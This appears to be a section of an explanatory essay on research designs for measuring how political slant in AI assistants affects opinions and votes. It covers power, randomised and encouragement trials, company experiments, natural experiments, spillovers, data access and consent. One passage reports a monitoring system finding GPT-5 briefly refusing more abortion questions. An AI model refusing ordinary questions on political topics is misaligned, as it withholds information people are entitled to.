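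Companies have faced this problem with far more data than political scientists usually get. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments with online advertising that cost $2.8 million. Their typical retail campaign costs 14 cents per person and has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per person over the period, with a standard deviation (SD) of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Even a campaign this profitable therefore has an effect of only 0.0047 SD.

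An experiment with two million people would probably detect an effect from such a campaign, while one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time. Measuring the return precisely is even harder. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide.

Small effects can matter in advertising because showing an advertisement costs little. Slant costs a developer nothing per reader, and changing one vote in 200 can decide a close election. But a change that small is hard to detect among the votes people would have cast anyway.

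Comparisons without random assignment are even less reliable. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the company shows it to people whose chance of buying was already ten percentage points higher than other people's, the gap in purchase rates between viewers and non-viewers will be about 600 times the advertisement's effect. Even if a statistical adjustment removed 99% of this bias, the remainder would be six times the effect. Similarly, if heavy users of assistants were two points more Democratic than other people for reasons a survey didn't capture, that difference would be four times as large as a half-point effect of slant.

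### Four designs

| Design | What it identifies | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to versions of an assistant | The effect of slant among people who agree to take part | Participants ask few political questions, or ask a different assistant |
| Random encouragement to use an assistant | The effect of the assistant compared with people's usual sources, among those who respond to the encouragement | The encouragement changes too few people's habits |
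| Experiment inside a company's product | The effect of slant in ordinary use | The company controls the data and can change the product midway |
| Natural experiment | The effect of whatever changed, on the people it changed for | Something else happened at the same time, or nobody saved the answers |

### Assigning people to versions

The most direct test of slant's effect randomly assigns participants to one of two versions of an assistant, which they use for several weeks. One version might keep its default slant while the other is instructed to be neutral. Researchers then need to check that the answers participants received differed in slant, since an instruction that reduces slant on test questions may have little effect on the questions participants ask.

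*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial in which one group would get an ordinary assistant, another would get the same model instructed to present several perspectives, and a third would get no assistant. It notes that participants may not use the tool and that people in the third group may use other AI systems. With 600 to 900 participants across the three groups, the trial would also be too small to reliably detect effects below 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, or about half that with excellent baseline measurements.

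An experiment on social media offers a model for this design. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). It had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

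Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led new users to follow conservative activists, and people who switch it off still see the accounts they follow. The two groups might also differ in some way the researchers didn't measure, since one had chosen the chronological feed.

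Most potential participants in a study of assistants have already used one, perhaps for years. If slant has lasting effects, removing it for a few weeks might not change their opinions, even if it shifted those opinions when they first encountered it. A study of new users would avoid this problem, but new users are becoming harder to find.

The positive result on X came from only 1,206 people. Judging by its confidence interval, an estimate had to exceed about 0.085 SD to be significant, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.12 SD. Dropout also matters more when effects are small. Of those who had to switch feeds, 22.7% left the study, compared with 20.9% of the rest. Gauthier and colleagues found that this didn't explain their results. But in a study looking for an effect of 0.02 SD, the same gap could produce an apparent effect of about that size if the extra dropouts differed from other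 participants by one SD.

The X experiment didn't need the company's help because it used a setting that users could change themselves. Researchers could similarly ask randomly chosen users of AI assistants to add a neutrality instruction to their own accounts. Participants would keep their usual assistant and its memory of them, and American readers have already perceived less slant in models given such instructions.

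### Encouraging people to use an assistant

Researchers can also change who uses the assistant without changing the assistant itself. They offer randomly chosen people a free subscription or a payment for using it, then compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not. Dividing the difference in votes between the two groups by the difference in use, as Martin and Yurukoglu did with Fox News viewing, gives the effect on people who used the assistant because of the offer.

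Weak encouragement requires a much larger sample. If it raises use by only 10 percentage points, the difference in votes between the groups is a tenth of the effect on users, and the study needs 100 times as many people as one in which everybody complies. The method also assumes that the encouragement changes votes only through use of the assistant. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment that faced this problem during the 2024 American elections, when people were paid to follow assigned accounts. Participants could earn $20 every two weeks by answering four out of five questions about the posts, and the questions were mostly about apolitical content so that the quiz would not teach them the political message.

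A trial in Benin applies the design to AI and voting. In *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, Eke and colleagues (2026) planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of April 12, 2026. They encourage a third of the students to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, another third to use the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and the rest to use neither. They measure outcomes including turnout and choice of candidate, and collect logs of what students ask. The registration lists the trial as ongoing, without results.

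With 1,000 students per group, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.125 SD, or six percentage points in a candidate's support. If the encouragement raises use by 50 percentage points, the effect on the students it prompts to use the assistant would have to be about 12 points to be reliably detected. The encouragement also began only ten days before the vote. A null result would therefore not rule out effects large enough to decide many elections.

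Because the trial compares a chatbot with students' usual sources, it can't isolate the effect of slant. A study that encouraged people to use different assistants would come closer to doing so. In the Washington Post's test, ChatGPT leaned left by 77 points and Gemini by seven, but the two products also differ in style, accuracy and willingness to answer.

### Experiments inside a company's product

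A developer could vary the slant of the assistant people already use and record every answer. If 21 million American adults ask chatbots about an election, two groups of 157,000 would together be only 1.5% of them, so there would be enough participants. The developer could assign each person to a version when they first ask a political question. The version couldn't have influenced whether they asked it, so the study could leave out everyone who never asked one without making the groups unequal.

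The closest precedent is a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced consenting users' usual feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly in three months.

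*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the experiments, which reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. Among 23,377 users, it found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including views of the candidates, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, that is six percentage points. The result is precise for survey research, but it would not rule out a five-point effect, ten times the half-point shift that could decide a close election.

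A third experiment paid people to leave the platforms altogether. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Nieman Lab reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even if the Facebook users were split equally between two groups, the study could reliably detect only a change of two points or more in a candidate's support, without adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

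The main dispute was over which version of the algorithm Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological feed. They reported that the ordinary algorithm showed people a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In separate data, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. The comparison was still fair because people were randomly assigned to the feeds, but its result applies only to the algorithm as it was in those months.

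According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Developers update assistants frequently, so a study lasting several weeks would need a dated record of each model version and its standing instructions.

Meta's involvement raised a second concern, because a company can influence what the public learns by agreeing to some experiments and not others. Nyhan and colleagues state that the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, received no payment and published their plan before seeing the data. Meta could not block results, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

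Galasso and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Democracy*, worked with a smaller organisation to build an experiment into Le Primarie delle Idee, an Italian platform where people propose policies and vote on them. For the final vote in October 2026, they planned to give users either no advice or AI-framed recommendations that matched their earlier activity or deliberately departed from it. The platform records votes, so the study doesn't depend on users remembering and truthfully reporting how they voted.

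However, the experiment tests open recommendations rather than slanted answers. Its plan calls for about 393 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The October registration contains no results. Finished trials of an assistant's slant over several weeks are still hard to find, so the trials in Benin and Italy are for now mainly evidence that such designs are feasible.

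### Updates, outages, bans and defaults

A model update can change an assistant's slant on a known date. If everyone receives it that day, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing how opinions changed among users and non-users, but only if the two groups' opinions would otherwise have moved in parallel. A gradual release in random order would be much better, because the users still on the old version would be a randomly chosen comparison group.

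When a study relies on a single launch date, it is hard to separate the effect of the launch from the effects of other events around that time. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political posts around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from a year earlier, and finds that posts became more polarised. But the American midterms had taken place three weeks before the launch, and a congressional committee referred Trump for prosecution three weeks after it. The researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates to see whether other moments produced similar results. They interpret their finding as a change in what people posted, not in what people believed.

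Some changes to assistants may be responses to politics. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe a system that puts the same questions to models every week. In September 2025, as Texas legislators debated restrictions on abortion medication, it found GPT-5 refusing more questions about abortion, but the increase disappeared a week later. If the debate caused the refusals, a researcher would struggle to separate their effect on opinion from that of the debate. The comparison is cleaner when a company releases an update because a new coding model is ready.

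An outage removes the assistant without changing its slant, so a study of one measures the effect of the assistant compared with what people use instead. Most outages are also too short to reach many voters. A ban lasts longer, but people find ways around it. When Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023, engagement with national news outlets' Facebook pages fell by about 64% and with local outlets' pages by 85%. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that users then began posting screenshots of articles in political groups. The researchers could measure these changes because they were already collecting data when the ban began.

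A phone maker that switched its default assistant would create a natural experiment similar to the accidental differences in Fox News's channel number. The switch would mainly change which assistant is used by people who don't care which one they use, so the result might not apply to committed users of either one.

### When the comparison group is affected too

These comparisons assume that a treated person has no influence on an untreated one. In a 2010 experiment with 61 million users, Facebook randomly showed messages encouraging people to vote. Public records for six million of them indicated that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that another 280,000 people voted because their close friends had seen the message. Comparing only those who saw it with those who did not would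 have missed most of the effect.

Ordinary conversation between users and non-users can make a comparison of the two groups understate the effect of slant, even when it doesn't change the average shift. Suppose half of a town uses an assistant whose slanted answers move them 2 points to the left. After people talk, the users are 1.6 points to the left of where they began and their neighbours are 0.4 points to the left. The average shift is still 1 point, but the difference between the groups has fallen from 2 points to 1.2.

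Assigning whole places to a version avoids much of this, because most close friends live near each other. It also lets researchers use official election results instead of surveys. But there are far fewer places than people. If the change in a party's vote between elections has a standard deviation of three points across similar counties, detecting a half-point effect takes about 565 counties per group. Detecting a 0.05-point effect would take about 56,500 per group, and the United States has only about 3,100 counties.

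Researchers can measure how the effect spreads to untreated people by varying how many people in each place receive the slanted version. They can then compare untreated people in places where many neighbours received it with those in places where nobody did. Online influence would still cross county lines, including through the AI-edited posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied.

### Getting the data

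Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't find out later how an assistant would have answered a question nobody asked at the time. They therefore want people outside the AI companies to record assistants' answers regularly, across many topics and systems, and keep the records permanently. They argue that researchers can't rely on AI companies to supply data, because social media companies restricted access over the years and AI companies face similar incentives. Such records would show when slant changed, but not who received which answer.

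Participants can supply that information themselves, as they did through a browser extension in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT. In the X experiment, an extension showed that 89% of the people who installed it were using their assigned feed, and 85% of the full sample said they had mostly or always used theirs. The figures are reassuringly close, although people who agree to install an extension may be more likely to follow instructions.

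Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a regulator request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to elections. The law applies more clearly to AI summaries within a designated search engine than to a separate assistant, which would itself have to fall within a designated service. Researchers could use Article 40 to learn which users received an update and when, but it does not require a company to run an experiment for them. Bagchi and colleagues argue that such laws could make independent audits possible if regulators enforce them properly.

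Privacy limits what researchers should collect. The proposed six-month trial would store only the topics of people's questions by default, because conversations can contain medical, financial and other private details. But researchers can't tell from topics alone whether an answer was slanted. One compromise is to score each answer's slant on the participant's own device and send only the score, though researchers could then never check it against the text.

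### Consent and elections

An experiment large enough to detect an effect on votes may also change votes. If 157,000 people receive a version that shifts support by half a point, about 785 of them vote differently. If those people are spread across a country, their votes would almost never change the result of an election. The county design is much riskier because, with 565 average-sized American counties in the treated group, the same half-point shift would change about 137,000 votes, including some in close local races.

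Removing slant is easier to defend than adding it, which is why Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. A study of assistants could likewise compare the default version with a more balanced one. Comparing a left-leaning version with an equally right-leaning one would double the expected difference and cut the required sample to a quarter, but it would expose people to slant they might not otherwise encounter.

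Randomising a planned update may add little risk, since the company was going to change everyone's answers anyway. But users who accept routine product changes have not necessarily agreed to let researchers study their politics, and a company could describe almost any experiment as an update.

Informed consent can weaken the effect under study. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, giving people a general warning that a model might be trying to persuade them cut the model's influence by about half. Researchers could tell participants that the study concerns AI and political attitudes, and explain the different versions of the assistant afterwards. If they wait until after the election, it will be too late to protect anyone's vote. If they explain before the election, as Lin and colleagues did in the United States, the study can no longer measure the effect on votes cast.

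### Checking a published claim

These questions apply to any study that claims to have found, or ruled out, an effect of slanted assistants:

- What did the comparison group use? A study that compares an assistant with no information measures learning as well as slant.
- Did chance decide who received the slant? If not, how small a remaining difference between the groups would be enough to produce the result?
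- Did the researchers record the answers people received, or assume them from an audit?
- When did they measure opinions, and were participants still using the assistant?
- Is the outcome an opinion, a stated intention or an actual vote, and does the figure show net movement across everyone or only among people likely to move?
- How large an effect could the study reliably detect? A significant result from a small sample is probably an overestimate.
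- Did more people drop out of one group than the other?
- Did the developer change the model during the study, and would the researchers have known?
- Who controlled the data, and did the researchers publish their plan before seeing it?

The most important figure in a null result is the edge of the confidence interval. An interval of ±0.12 SD excludes a shift of more than six percentage points on an evenly divided question, but not a shift of half a point. Left-wing and right-wing users could also have moved in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. If the study removed slant from experienced users, it doesn't rule out an effect on new ones. It may also have missed influence that reached the comparison group through friends if it assigned individuals rather than groups.

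The result is also specific to the product and period studied. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the 2020 project on Facebook and Instagram, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the findings apply to the algorithms of autumn 2020, and that a longer study, or one outside a divisive campaign, might have found something else.
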